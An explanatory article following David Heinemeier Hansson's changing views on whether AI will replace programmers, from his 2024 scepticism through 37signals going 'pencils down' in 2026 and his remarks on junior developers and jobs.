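# David Heinemeier Hansson on whether AI will replace programmers

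## The forecasts of early 2025 and Hansson's objections, to January 2026

David Heinemeier Hansson, known as DHH, is a Danish programmer who created Ruby on Rails in 2003. Rails is an open-source framework for building web applications. It supplies code that nearly every website needs, such as code for storing records in a database, so that programmers don't have to rewrite it for each site. According to his website, Shopify, Airbnb and GitHub were all first built with Rails. He is also co-owner and chief technology officer of 37signals, which makes the project-management tool Basecamp and the email service HEY, and sits on Shopify's board. During 2025 he doubted claims that AI was about to take over programmers' work, but by September 2026 he was telling a conference of programmers to stop writing code by hand.

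The dispute depends partly on which form of AI programming help people had in mind. With autocomplete, the earliest form, a model suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. A chatbot answers questions in a separate window, and the programmer decides what to copy across. A coding agent carries out a whole task by reading and editing a project's files, running the tests, finding what failed and trying again. It can do this because its harness, the software around the model, lets it use a terminal, a file system and the web. Agents were only starting to reach ordinary programmers when the forecasts of early 2025 came out.

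### What Zuckerberg and Amodei predicted

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025 that Meta and the other companies working on the problem would probably have an AI that year that could be "a sort of mid-level engineer at your company that can write code". A mid-level engineer completes ordinary tasks without the close guidance a junior needs, but doesn't yet design whole systems as a senior does. ITPro's *A sign of things to come in software development?* (2025) also reports his predictions that the AI would be very expensive to run at first and then get cheaper, and that "over time" a lot of the code in Meta's apps would come from "AI engineers instead of people engineers". He gave no date for this change, which he expected to leave people freer to do creative things.

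Dario Amodei predicted faster change and gave more figures. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in the week of 13 March 2025. He thought AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, or by mid-September 2025 at the latest. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. It isn't clear whose code he meant. The Fortune reporter Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all the code anyone produced, while some listeners thought he meant only Anthropic's.

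Amodei qualified this in the same answer, saying that a programmer would still have to specify the conditions the code must meet, decide what the application as a whole should be, fit new code to code that others had written, and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make people more productive as long as they still had these tasks to do. He also expected AI to take over these tasks in time, saying that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems," but he gave no date for this.

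Other executives disagreed at once. Arvind Krishna of IBM said AI could write 20 to 30% of code, Fore reported. That estimate was cautious even then, since Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was already saying that AI wrote more than 25% of his company's new code.

### Three claims that people ran together

ITPro opened its report on Zuckerberg's interview by suggesting that Meta could start replacing engineers in 2025. Fore wrote that Amodei's prediction could eliminate thousands of jobs. Neither Zuckerberg nor Amodei had quite said these things.

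The claim that AI will write most code is about where the code comes from. Amodei made this prediction and gave dates for it. Zuckerberg predicted more loosely that AI would write "a lot of" Meta's code at some later time.

Zuckerberg's claim that AI matches a mid-level engineer was about ability. On an earnings call the same month he used nearly the same standard, "a good mid-level engineer", but allowed that the dramatic change might not come until 2026. Amodei's 90% didn't depend on AI having that ability, because a model can write nine lines in ten while a person directs it and does all the specifying, designing and checking on Amodei's list.

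Zuckerberg's phrase about "people engineers" and Amodei's remark about the islands both suggest that companies will need fewer programmers, but neither man said when or how many fewer. This claim also doesn't follow from the other two. A firm could let AI write nearly all its code and still keep its whole staff busy, or it could cut staff while people still wrote most of the code, if AI made each of them fast enough. Krishna argued for the reverse, saying that a company whose programmers get more done wins market share and can then offer more products.

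### The premise trap

Hansson's earliest objection, his essay *The premise trap*, predates both Zuckerberg's and Amodei's forecasts. The technology site Villpress dates it to December 2024 in *Ruby on Rails Creator Says AI Coding Tools Are ‘Superb Junior Programmers’*.

Hansson knew this trap from working with junior programmers. A junior's first draft rests on some assumption about how to solve the problem, and the reviewer keeps improving the details and asks far too late whether the assumption was any good. He found the same thing with AI, which he compared to "a superb junior programmer". It had an encyclopedic knowledge of syntax and APIs (the commands through which one program uses another), but it produced "overly-complicated, subtly-defective solutions". In both Ruby and JavaScript, he kept finding needless dependencies on outside code, wordy passages and architectural dead ends.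 After a year of using these models, he had yet to see one write great code in a field he knew well.

To check the assumptions in an AI's design, a senior programmer has to understand the choices behind it, and Hansson thought this took as long as doing the work. He concluded that asking AI for an entire system would rarely save time, at least for someone who cared about the quality of the result. People who couldn't program had told him about a similar problem. They got a prototype within minutes, but further work set them back more than it helped.

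He was mostly describing the tools he had at the time. He wrote "at the moment" and "as of right now", hoped that AI would rise to senior level as the best juniors do, and closed by wishing that the piece would "age badly within a few short years". He gave one reason why progress might stall. Models had learned from tutorials and simplified answers on the web, while human seniors had learned about trade-offs inside companies' private code. He tentatively guessed that the next big leap would come only after models had been trained on a lot of that code.

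It is harder to say when the argument about checking might stop applying. A better model makes fewer bad assumptions, but a reviewer who doesn't know which ones are bad still has to look for them. Checking takes less work only if the programmer trusts the model enough to read less, or can test the result without retracing the design.

### Pleasure and skill

Hansson's best-known remark comes from a blog post of 13 May 2025, *Coding should be a vibe!* (Heinemeier Hansson, 2025). He praised AI as a pair programmer, meaning a colleague who sits alongside and makes suggestions while somebody else types, but wrote, "I'd retire before permanently handing it the keyboard to drive the code." He did not object to handing it over for an occasional experiment.

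Hansson was criticizing vibe coding, in which a person describes the software they want and accepts the AI's code while reading little or none of it. He suspected that it appealed to programmers because so many of them worked in languages and frameworks they disliked. Ruby's designer had designed the language to make programmers happy, and for Hansson writing it was the best part of the job. He had refused promotion into management for most of his career, and he saw no reason to become "a project manager for a murder of AI crows" now.

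This objection is a preference, so no improvement in AI can answer it. But a person can hate the idea of giving up writing code and still expect that nearly everyone will, and Hansson came close to that position himself. In the same post he allowed that writing code might one day be a hobby without economic value, like tending horses for transport, and he said he wouldn't bet against the models' advance.

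He discussed the same points at much greater length with the podcaster Lex Fridman, in an interview released on 12 July 2025 as Lex Fridman Podcast's *DHH* (2025), and added a worry about losing skill. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*, Hansson used AI all day in a separate window to look up APIs, offer second opinions and explain Unix commands that he was embarrassed not to know. He had also tried Cursor and Windsurf, editors that let a model write code directly into the program, and disliked the effect on him: "I can literally feel competence draining out of my fingers."

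He gave the example of Omakub, his own setup for the Linux system Ubuntu. He wrote it in Bash, a command language in which he had never done serious work, and let AI produce much of the code. He noticed that he kept asking for the same conditional, the "if this, then that" of a program, because he had never typed it and so hadn't learned it. Once he began typing the code himself, he remembered it. He guessed from his own experience, without any measurement, that a day with AI as a tutor left him half a percent smarter, and a day of letting AI write the code left him half a percent dumber. Long before AI, he had also watched good programmers lose touch with the craft after a promotion filled their days with meetings.

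Fridman countered that correcting AI's code might be a separate skill that a person could train, and that a tool might make learners type certain parts themselves. Hansson rejected the first idea. Every good editor he had worked with on his books was also a good writer, and he thought the same held for code: "You have to be a doer first." He said prompting was "absolutely not enough" for a young person who wanted to become a programmer.

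This is the broadest of Hansson's objections, because it is about how people learn and would apply even to a flawless model. But he saw that the loss of skill matters only as long as somebody has to judge whether the code works. He thought it entirely possible that AI would soon produce complete, excellent systems from a clumsy request, "but then there's no skill left" for a specialist to sell. Still, he expected that somebody would have to judge the code for the foreseeable future.

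Hansson also had more ordinary complaints about the products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was too slow for him, and waiting for it reminded him of the days when programmers made tea while their code compiled. He said vibe-coded programs looked finished but stored passwords in plain text, and that past a certain size, each fix broke something else. He expected the security mistakes to go away, and he found it almost encouraging that bad human programmers have the same trouble with fixes.

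### His answer to the forecasts

Hansson did respond to Amodei in the Fridman interview, though not by name. He said the "Anthropic CEO" seemed to think that AI would be writing 90% of all code by the end of the year, and Hansson was "more than a little bit skeptical about that". Amodei's own forecast was for a few months earlier. No similar reply to Zuckerberg is known. When Hansson ranked AI against junior programmers, he was answering a general claim about its ability, which Zuckerberg shared.

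Hansson's scepticism rested on his view that nobody could see even six months ahead. He gave the example of aviation, where the jet came about forty years after the Wright brothers. Anyone extrapolating from that progress in 1942 would have expected routine flights to the stars, yet the basic design of airliners has changed little since the 1950s. Fridman offered Moore's law as a counterexample, since transistors kept shrinking for decades. Hansson couldn't tell which pattern AI would follow and didn't claim to. His argument will never go out of date, but it is a rather weak objection to Amodei because it counts just as much against anyone who is confident that progress will stop.

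Hansson's view on jobs was closer to the forecasters' than his later reputation suggests. He told Fridman that "we perhaps have seen the peak" of programming's economic value. Large companies were no longer hiring as they had five years before, and Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, had told staff to ask whether AI could do the work before they hired anybody. Hansson also mentioned the opposite possibility, that cheaper code would lead people to buy more of it. But he denied that AI was ready to replace programmers. At 37signals he could not yet give an agent a project and walk away.

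### The flickering light bulb

On 16 January 2026, Slashdot's *Ruby on Rails Creator Says AI Coding Tools Still Can't Match Most* (2026) described a newer interview with Hansson, an episode of the podcast Next Token that was already some weeks old. Thorsten Ball, one of the hosts, wrote in his last newsletter of 2025, *Joy & Curiosity #67*, that he had talked to Hansson that week and was still thinking about the conversation a few days later. This puts the recording in December.

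Hansson compared AI's coding to "a flickering light bulb" that lights up the whole room for a moment, then leaves it black again two seconds later. He also said AI did a worse job than most of the junior programmers he had dealt with. A year earlier he had called it a superb junior, so his opinion had, if anything, gone down while the tools improved, though he may just have been speaking more loosely. In any case, unreliability was a fault of the current models, and the hosts called the episode "Why AI Isn't Writing My Code (Yet)".

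He also said that people had written 95% of the code for Fizzy, a new 37signals product that shows tasks as cards moving across a board. This is almost the reverse of Amodei's proportion, but the sources disagree on what the 95% refers to. Slashdot applied it to Fizzy's code. Ball remembered it as the share of his own code that Hansson still wrote by hand. According to the show's description, reproduced on Video Highlight's *DHH*, Hansson believed that 95% of the code was "still better written by humans", which is a judgement of quality. On any reading, the figure comes from a company whose technology chief loved typing code and had said so all year. It reflects how 37signals chose to work in 2025 and doesn't show how much of Fizzy an agent could have written.

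Hansson's last objection was to the claim about jobs. He doubted that a typical software business could dismiss half its programmers and still go faster. As evidence he offered his own firm, 37signals, which wrote nearly everything by hand and which he didn't feel was falling behind. According to the automated summary on Video Highlight, he compared such promises to those made for cloud computing, which in his experience had often left companies with higher costs and bigger teams. The comparison is a fair warning about sales talk. His evidence from 37signals is weaker, because he had no similar firm that had switched to agents to compare it with. He limited his objection to people who said that AI could "already" do this, and left open whether it could in the future.

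According to the same summary, every developer at 37signals still used AI daily, and it saved time in sorting reports of security flaws. Only about 1% of the reports that outsiders sent in described a genuine problem, and AI filtered out enough of the others that a programmer might have to read 20 or fewer instead of 100. For customer support, Hansson thought even a 90% success rate was too low, because the other 10% of customers would be angry. An earlier trial of AI in support had failed, and he was planning another.

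Hansson's view was already changing while programmers argued over the light bulb. In a post that same January, which Villpress quotes, he called the code that agents were producing "leagues ahead" of what he had seen from AI in early 2025.

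## How Hansson came to stop writing code by hand, November 2025 to September 2026

Hansson dates the change to 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5. He tried it two days later on a couple of tasks and found the code "uncannily close to what I would've written", he recalled in a second Lex Fridman Podcast interview in August 2026.

Hansson had come to agents rather late. He thought he first installed Claude Code in September 2025, about six months after its release, but he may have misremembered the month, because he had complained to Fridman in July that it was slow. Tobi Lütke had tried to tell him what was coming. Hansson read the memo on AI that Lütke sent to Shopify's staff and thought it "a little much", because when he tried AI himself it wrote code he didn't like and kept interrupting him.

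### Why he credits the harness

Hansson was struck by how well Opus 4.5 could operate his computer, though he wasn't sure it was much smarter than Opus 4, which he had used in the summer. With a chatbot, he had to run the code himself and paste any error message back. An agent could find and fix many of its own mistakes before he saw the result.

The harness also addressed a complaint that had little to do with code quality, which was that autocomplete interrupted Hansson while he was typing, like a pair programmer who kept stealing the keyboard. An agent worked separately and gave him something to review, which felt to him more like working with a team. He offered all this as an impression and had no measurements to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

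### "Promoting AI agents"

In *Promoting AI agents*, Hansson (2026) reported that by early January agents had helped him fix small bugs, finish substantial features and draft some major new projects. He now thought they could make "production-grade contributions to real-life code bases". But they still needed human supervision, and pure vibe coding remained "an aspirational dream" for his professional work. He was also "nowhere close" to having agents write 90% or more of his code, at least while he kept up his standards.

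He recorded the podcast in December and published the essay on 7 January 2026, so the essay is the later statement. Slashdot reported his podcast remark about the flickering light bulb nine days after the essay came out, which would have made it look as if he had changed his mind back. The two statements agree on a good deal. He said that people wrote 95% of his company's new product, and he did not claim that agents write 90% of his code. The statements differ on the quality of AI's work, since in the podcast he ranked AI below most junior programmers.

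Hansson later called 24 November "the exact moment" when everything changed, but his own views took longer to change. On the podcast, several weeks after trying Opus 4.5, he was still describing AI as a light that kept going out.

### Basecamp 5

Agents gained new abilities over the next few weeks. In a 5 February post, Hansson described trying OpenClaw, software that gives an AI its own machine and a long-term memory. He sent his agent, Kef, an invitation to Fizzy and told it to sign up, but Kef got stuck because it had no email address. Hansson suggested HEY, and Kef opened an account there on its first attempt, using the same web pages as a human customer. In early spring, harnesses began to divide a job among sub-agents, which work on separate parts of it at the same time. Hansson said that using eight sub-agents might cut the time for a task to a fifth or a tenth. He still had to steer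 the work and check the results.

37signals was then finishing Basecamp 5, a new version of its main product, and for a while it believed the problem of programming was "solved". The designers knew what features they wanted, so the company let them vibe code the last ones. They submitted their work as pull requests, sets of proposed changes that somebody reviews before they are added to the main program. Most looked reasonable individually, but after 20 or 30 had been added, the architecture was full of holes, according to FastTube's *DHHが語る「手書きコードの終わり」とエージェント時代のRails* (2026), a Japanese summary of Hansson's later conference speech. Programmers had to repair it by hand.

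Suppose a designer uses an agent to build a feature that has to check which customers may see a file. The agent writes its own version of the rule because that is the quickest way to finish the feature. The feature works, and one extra copy does little harm. But if the same thing happens in ten features, a programmer changing the rule has to find all ten copies and will probably miss one. A reviewer who looks at each pull request separately may never notice the problem.

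37signals decided that the technology wasn't ready, so it went back to reviewing everything manually and let only programmers handle the code. On 26 May, Hansson announced Basecamp 5, which still contained a lot of handwritten code. But the designers may have returned soon. In the introduction to an interview from the week of the release, Russell (2026, *On Rails — DHH*) mentioned designers and product managers working directly in the code.

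By September Hansson thought the retreat had been a mistake. He believed the designers' method would probably have worked as planned with Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in June. In *Hardly Promethean*, the Rails developer Jared Norman concluded instead from the same events that code had become easy to produce but coordination was still hard. If he is right, a better model will improve each feature, but somebody will still have to keep the features consistent.

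Hansson might be right that a stronger model can do some of that work too, by finding an existing rule instead of writing another copy. But 37signals released Basecamp 5 before Fable was available and never repeated the experiment on it with Fable, so going back to manual review was a sensible way to finish the product. Hansson was more cautious in August, when he already had Fable. He told Fridman that vibe coding on a large existing product still required a programmer to keep the architecture intact, though he added that things had improved a great deal since February.

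### The agent picks the route

Progress seemed to stall in the spring. New models kept arriving, but Hansson remembered people trying Opus 4.6 and asking to have Opus 4.5 back. For him, the stall ended with Fable. FastTube reported that he had been able to get agents to do things before then, but now he wanted to merge what they produced, even when he hadn't told them how to build it.

He told Fridman in August that his way of working had changed since the spring, when he had directed the agent and corrected it as it worked. Now he gave it a problem, or just a vague idea, and it decided how to solve it. He compared this to satellite navigation, which drivers once watched carefully in case it sent them into the harbour. He claimed this degree of trust only for the kind of work he was doing at the time.

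His main example was Omarchy, a version of the Linux operating system. He had started it in the summer of 2025 and written its early scripts by hand. He had just released an edition called Quattro after three months' work, and he hadn't written any of its code himself. He had looked over the general shape of all the code and checked the critical parts line by line, but he had left much of the code for the screen's menus and panels unread.

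Agents also took over much of the reviewing. Hansson had merged more than 1,000 pull requests in those three months, and about 400 more were waiting. Many of the merged ones came from people who weren't programmers or who normally worked on other kinds of software. Agents weeded out duplicates and bad ideas, tested the bug fixes on a simulated computer and gave him a summary, and he decided what to accept.

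Hansson found Basecamp and HEY "surprisingly tricky" by comparison. He had learned one reason from working on Basecamp 5, and another was that people work on such products in teams. In most companies, he said, writing the code is only a small part of the job, and people spend their time on discussion and approval. To get the largest gains, one person has to deal with the agents directly. Omarchy suited this well because Hansson could decide for himself what it should be.

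### Whether his opinions had changed

Hansson told Fridman that he had "the same opinions" as a year before. He hadn't liked autocomplete but had liked chatbots as tutors, and then agents had changed what was available.

This is true of some of his opinions. He still disliked autocomplete, and he still refused to call a vibe coder a programmer. His complaints about the quality of AI's code applied to the tools he had at the time, so he could drop them without contradicting himself when the tools improved.

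But elsewhere in the same interview he said he no longer believed that all the ideas would come from people, as he had until the end of February. He said that nine months earlier he would probably have accused anyone who talked as he now did of "AI psychosis". He agreed with Fridman that he had been "a hater". Russell had already written in June that Hansson had "reversed" his position on writing every character by hand.

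The tools only partly explain that reversal. In May 2025 he had objected to permanently giving up the keyboard because typing Ruby was the part of the job he loved, and a better agent doesn't make typing less enjoyable. He came to value that pleasure less, relative to everything an agent let him build.

### Pencils down

Hansson gave the opening speech at Rails World, a conference for Rails programmers, in Austin on 23 September 2026. He announced that 37signals had gone "pencils down" a few weeks earlier, meaning that its programmers no longer normally wrote code by hand. Jaison Coelho, in *Be Q, Not James Bond*, described typing code there as an exception that needs a justification, like an error in a live product. If an agent fails, a programmer may write the code for a while, but the company then has to work out why the agent failed and fix the cause.

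He also said, "I have retired from being a professional programmer." In 2025 he had sworn he would retire before permanently letting AI write his code. He has since done both, and now calls himself a maker.

Then he asked who in the audience still wrote a substantial amount of code by hand each week. About five of the 1,200 people there raised their hands, according to Andy Croll's *Look at all the things he's not doing* (2026). A show of hands is a rough method, and some people may have been reluctant to look old-fashioned just after a speaker had declared their way of working obsolete, but the result is hard to dismiss altogether. Croll wasn't surprised, because he thinks of Rails programmers as tinkerers who adopt things early. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about programmers at banks or hospitals.

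Croll thought Hansson was "directionally right", and had just shipped 21 bug fixes in a day himself, after reviewing them all. But he complained that Hansson was sure of the destination and said very little about how to get there. Croll is still working out how much code he needs to read when he can check the result in other ways, and the speech gave him no practical help with that.

Hansson offered his own output as evidence of the change. Norman reports in *What About Rails?* that Hansson claimed to have written 150,000 lines of code in August, compared with about 30,000 a year before language models. That is 60 times his old monthly rate. He also said that in 20 months he had produced half as much code as in the previous 21 years. At 30,000 lines a year for those 21 years, the 20-month total would be 315,000 lines, nearly half of them written in August.

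He admitted that lines of code are a poor measure, and they are especially poor in his case. About half his code over the past two decades was in Ruby, a compact language, but this year Ruby made up only 3%. Much of the rest was Rust, which takes more lines to do the same thing, and he let agents write more of it than necessary, "in a way I would never tolerate from my Ruby code". He was producing far more software than before, but these figures don't show how much more.

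José Valim, who created the programming language Elixir, asked why someone with such powers hadn't made Rails ten times better. Norman answered that Hansson had built only things he wanted for himself, such as a calculator, a video editor and another version of Linux, all of which already existed in some form. Hansson had made a similar point to Fridman, that most organizations were short of ideas and taste rather than the capacity to write code.

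### The HEY rewrite

One of Hansson's examples was a new version of HEY. The old version is a web application built with Rails, because a small team couldn't have maintained a separate app for every kind of phone and computer. 37signals was now using agents to build six such apps and hadn't written a line of them by hand. It was also rewriting HEY's server program in Rust, a fast language that Hansson considers the ugliest of the last 40 years. He reported that the new program needed 99% less processor time and 95% less memory. By his rough estimate, a single Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, could handle HEY at its busiest.

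These savings don't measure how good AI is at programming, because Rust normally runs much faster than Ruby and the new server no longer has to put together web pages. Agents made the rewrite cheap enough for a small company to attempt. Norman pointed out that the project was a week old and that customers weren't using it yet. A rewritten program often looks fast and simple before it has to handle all the unusual cases that the old one handled.

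Email is also a favourable case. In *Pencils Down, Notation Up* (2026), on his blog intertwingly, the programmer Sam Ruby wrote that he could see the logic of using Rust there, because the agents can check their work against the old HEY. If the two servers treat the same message differently, something is wrong, and people can find that out without reading the code.

Hansson hands a task to an agent as he would to a colleague and later judges the result without reading the code. According to komagata (2026), in *Rails World 2026 DHHキーノートの日本語要約*, he considers his ignorance of Rust an advantage because it stops him interfering in how the agent does the work. This is a break with his view in 2025, when he told Fridman that people had to learn to write code well before they could edit it well.

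Ernesto Tagwerker, who was in the audience, disagreed with Hansson about both Rust and leaving code unread (*DHH, AI, and the Future of Rails*, 2026). Hansson had written after the speech that Rust was only an intermediate step, and that agents would soon write the machine code that processors run. Ruby agreed with much of this but thought people and agents would still need a readable original to edit when the software had to change.

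To show why, he used a compiler to translate Campfire, a chat program by 37signals, from Rails into the older language C. The Rails version was about 60,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads), which an agent could take in all at once. The C version was about 4 million. "Boosts", one of Campfire's features, appeared on 20 lines of the original and 1,220 lines of the translation. As Ruby noted, the totals aren't quite comparable because the C version also includes the Rails framework, but all 1,220 of those lines came from Campfire itself.

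Ruby's numbers are a good reason to keep the short version, though he measured the size of the code, not how well agents could edit it. An agent writing Rust directly would also produce much tidier code than a compiler does. The new HEY will be a better test when 37signals has to change it after a year or two of use.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Hansson began his speech by saying that nobody knew where all this would end and that any prediction would be out of date in 20 minutes. He went on to say that writing code by hand no longer made economic sense for the vast majority of programmers at the vast majority of companies, and he predicted that by the end of the year this would be true of "virtually all domains, virtually all programmers, virtually all companies". In July 2025 he had answered Amodei's forecast by saying that nobody could see even six months ahead.

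Norman accused Hansson of generalizing from a best case. Hansson is an expert who works on his own products at a company he partly owns, so he can decide for himself which risks to take. Norman borrowed the argument from another programmer, Varun Gandhi, who held that writing code was never the largest cost of software, even counting design and debugging. A company also has to release each change, maintain it and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Hansson's account of how teams spend their time supports at least part of this.

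Others minded the tone more than the forecast. Hansson had told the audience that pessimism was for "losers". He had said little about Rails itself, except that its conventions suited agents and that it remained a good choice for services like Basecamp, which people want to use without installing anything. Julik Tarkhanov (2026), in *Living in the Weimar era of Ruby*, already assumed that AI would write the code. He was depressed to hear the creator of Rails tell its community, as Tarkhanov understood it, that he no longer cared and neither should they.

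Hansson returned to the subject on 6 October in an essay called "Over my dead pencil". He opened by repeating that people would no longer write "the vast majority of code by hand", since paying them to type it was "simply not an economically viable enterprise going forward". This version of the claim is easier to defend than the one he made in Austin, because it sets no date and allows for some people still writing code themselves.

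## What Hansson says in 2026 about programming jobs and junior developers

Hansson gave his fullest account of programming jobs on Gergely Orosz's podcast, The Pragmatic Engineer, in an episode released on 8 April 2026. According to the automatic transcript in Metacast's *DHH's new way of writing code* (2026), he said that "if I was gonna bet", the world had already seen "peak programmer". By programmers he meant people who had trained for the job, at university or through long practice, and he said companies wouldn't need "the same number of them to do the same amount of work". In July 2025 he had told Fridman that the economic value of programming might have peaked, and in 2026 he extended the idea to the number of programmers.

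### Peak programmer

Hansson said programmers could command high salaries because a company could make only as much software as its programmers could build. A product manager who wanted a new feature used to wait perhaps four weeks for it. If agents do the building, he said, and especially if a product manager can get a working change straight from an agent, the scarce skill becomes knowing what to build and for whom. Hansson admitted that he used to think a lot of product management was "bullshit".

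A standard reply to this is Jevons paradox, the idea that when something gets cheaper, people may want so much more of it that the total effort spent making it goes up. Hansson agreed that people would produce more software than ever, but he didn't think this would save every programmer's job. If agents let one programmer do the work of five, demand for software has to grow fivefold to keep the same number of programmers busy.

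Whether demand grows that much depends on the employer. Hansson said that companies like 37signals always have more features they could add, so they can use the extra capacity. But in many companies software is a cost centre, which they have to pay for but don't sell. Such a company needs a fixed job done and will do it at a tenth of the cost if it can. He guessed that most software development is of this kind, though he gave no figures.

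Even 37signals isn't a very encouraging example. It had about 60 staff, including about 20 programmers, and when Orosz asked whether the team would grow, Hansson said that the same people could now do much more and that this was enough. One of the programmers, Jeremy, had spent a couple of days speeding up the fastest 1% of the company's server requests from about four milliseconds to less than half a millisecond, a project Hansson would never have approved before. More efficient programming did create new work, as the Jevons paradox predicts, but an existing employee did it.

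### Why he thought seniors would gain most

Hansson didn't expect the peak to affect all programmers. He said that really good ones were "more valuable than ever" and that the most senior people at 37signals had gained the most from agents.

He explained this by saying that agents still made mistakes, so somebody had to judge whether their code would work before a company released it to millions of people. Senior developers could do this because they knew how the whole system fitted together and had long reviewed juniors' code. A senior could run many agents at once, reject the bad results and correct the rest, and might get five or ten times as much done. A junior could produce code just as fast with the same agents but couldn't tell which of it was safe to release.

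Hansson's example from outside his own company was Amazon. He had seen a story the day before about major outages there, and in his account Amazon's analysis had concluded that juniors could no longer release agents' code without review. He thought most companies were coming to the same conclusion. But a rule like this only shows where managers think the risk is. Finding out whether seniors judge agents' code better would also require knowing how often the code they approved had failed.

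Hansson also said that if agents make a senior's hour worth ten times as much, the company loses ten times as much work when the senior spends that hour teaching a junior. He said it wasn't clear how this would turn out, but he thought the junior's role was "suddenly more tenuous than it was six, nine months ago".

A company that stops training juniors will eventually run short of seniors, unless it no longer needs them. Hansson bet that agents would themselves reach senior level and stop making mistakes, though "who knows when, who knows how". He compared this to Tesla's self-driving software, which in his experience had taken about 18 months to go from needing close attention to driving better than he did. Orosz replied that he had recently been in a driverless Waymo taxi that got stuck on a narrow street where a truck had parked, and a human operator had to step in. If Hansson is right,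 seniors will lose their advantage too, because it depends on agents making mistakes that only seniors can catch.

### Whether juniors are really worse off

37signals is a poor place to compare seniors with juniors, since most of its programmers are experienced. Hansson estimated that the company had looked at tens of thousands of applicants over the years and employed about 100 programmers. He admitted that working with such good people had sometimes given him a "twisted perspective" on what an average programmer could do. His experience is good evidence that excellent seniors benefit from agents, but it is little evidence of what a junior might gain at a company with thorough tests and patient reviewers.

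He also told Orosz a story that doesn't fit his argument very well. Before one release of Omarchy, about 250 pull requests were waiting, and he used Claude to get through 100 of them in 90 minutes. At least half involved things he knew nothing about, and he considered Claude a better reviewer of those than himself. He was relying on the AI's judgement there, much as a junior would have to.

In February 2026, participants at a Thoughtworks consultancy retreat on the future of software engineering came to nearly the opposite conclusion about juniors. They thought AI made juniors more profitable, because it shortened the early period in which a new programmer costs more than they produce, and because juniors had fewer old habits to unlearn. They considered mid-level engineers the most exposed, since many had joined during the long hiring boom and might never have learned the fundamentals. The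 software engineer Sean Goedecke, however, was worried about junior hiring.

Hansson considered what an hour of teaching costs, while the retreat's argument depends on how many hours a junior needs. If a senior's hour becomes worth five times as much, but a junior who can ask an AI needs only a tenth as much help, teaching that junior costs half what it used to. If the junior still needs half as much help as before, teaching costs two and a half times as much. Hansson had no figures for this, but his experience gives some support to the Thoughtworks view. Even in 2025, when he wouldn't let AI write his code, he thought it was a great tutor.

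Hansson told Orosz that companies would no longer take almost anyone who could program. He said that at 37signals, people who had already worked with someone there had done much better than people who answered job ads. He advised programmers to work hard even at a bad company, because a colleague there might recommend them later. This is sensible advice for people with a job, but juniors looking for their first one have no former colleagues to recommend them.

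### What he told Fridman in August

By August, Hansson thought experience mattered less. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his knowledge of programming had held him back for a while, because he kept telling agents how to do things when describing the problem would have got better results. He was sure that some programmers would do worse with agents than people who couldn't program but were good at deciding what a product should do.

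He also described a study at Shopify from around the start of the year. Shopify's chief technology officer used agents to trace past failures to the code changes that caused them, and found that changes reviewed by agents had caused fewer failures than changes reviewed by people. The agents may just have reviewed easier changes. But if agents are better reviewers, senior programmers are losing the advantage that Hansson described to Orosz.

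When Fridman asked about programmers who feared for their careers, Hansson said he sympathized "hugely". He thought people were in trouble if all they had loved about programming was turning somebody else's instructions into code, but that those who wanted to build things were not in trouble and the world might need far more of them. He called the employment statistics "fuzzy" and noted that some showed more job openings.

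He gave historical examples of machines creating jobs and of machines eliminating them. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. Harvesting machines removed most of the work in the fields. He thought programmers might have most in common with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed weaving machines in the early 19th century, because the Luddites were also skilled, liked their work and had good conditions. The comparison is gloomy for programmers, since the weavers lost their trade while customers got cheap clothes.

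In the podcast he recorded in December 2025, Hansson doubted that a typical software business could lay off half its programmers and still go faster. In 2026, he said that a company with a fixed set of tasks might suddenly need only a tenth of the people. He called this "tragic and difficult in the moment for the individual being laid off" but "amazing for the economy at large", because those people could then do something more productive.

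Hansson didn't think AI had caused the layoffs already under way. Companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, he said, and AI was "a convenient excuse" for getting rid of them. But he did expect AI to expose jobs that had never achieved much. He had heard a hopeful answer to job losses from Tobi Lütke of Shopify, who pointed out that Formula 1 employs tens of thousands of people just to race cars in a circle. If AI took half of today's jobs, people might invent equally frivolous new ones.

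Hansson expected very small teams to do well. When Fridman wondered who would write a Linux replacement for the video editor Adobe Premiere, Hansson was certain that one person could. But he had preferred small teams long before AI, and said he had always doubted that hundreds of programmers could do anything productive together. Smaller teams don't necessarily mean fewer programmers, because there could be more teams.

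Hansson told Fridman that a young developer should find out what AI can do today and build things, preferably among other enthusiasts, instead of trying to guess what AI will be like two models from now. He added that a programmer who had spent the past year hiking in the Himalayas could catch up in two weeks, but such a person already knows how to program. He never quite said who should still learn. In 2025 he had insisted that beginners write code themselves, but he no longer thought a person had to be a programmer to make useful software.

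### Painters, farm workers and switchboard operators

In his September speech at Rails World, Hansson told programmers to put down their pencils. He compared their situation to that of portrait painters after the arrival in 1900 of the Kodak Brownie, a cheap camera that almost anybody could use. Software could boom without a boom for programmers, just as people with cameras made far more portraits than painters ever had, without needing a painter. In August he had offered Fridman a happier example in Picasso, who trained as a realistic painter and then moved on to Cubism, but few portrait painters could have had Picasso's career.

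On 7 October, Heinemeier Hansson (2026) published the essay "Redundancy is the engine of progress". It opens with the decline of farming, which employed 90% of Americans in the 18th century and around 1% today. He adds that the hundreds of thousands of telephone switchboard jobs of the 1950s have all gone, and that word processing largely eliminated the jobs of well over a million typists.

His figure for the operators is right. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) puts the number in 1950 at 350,000, and attributes much of the fall in the number of farmers to the tractor. The essay's examples are persuasive as an argument about society in the long run, because hardly anyone would want to go back to a country where nine people in ten had to grow food.

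The operators themselves did worse. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used census records to follow them as AT&T replaced manual switchboards with machines, city by city. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators* (2024), they report that operators in the affected cities were less likely to be working at the next census, a decade later, and that those who were working were more likely to be in lower-paid jobs.

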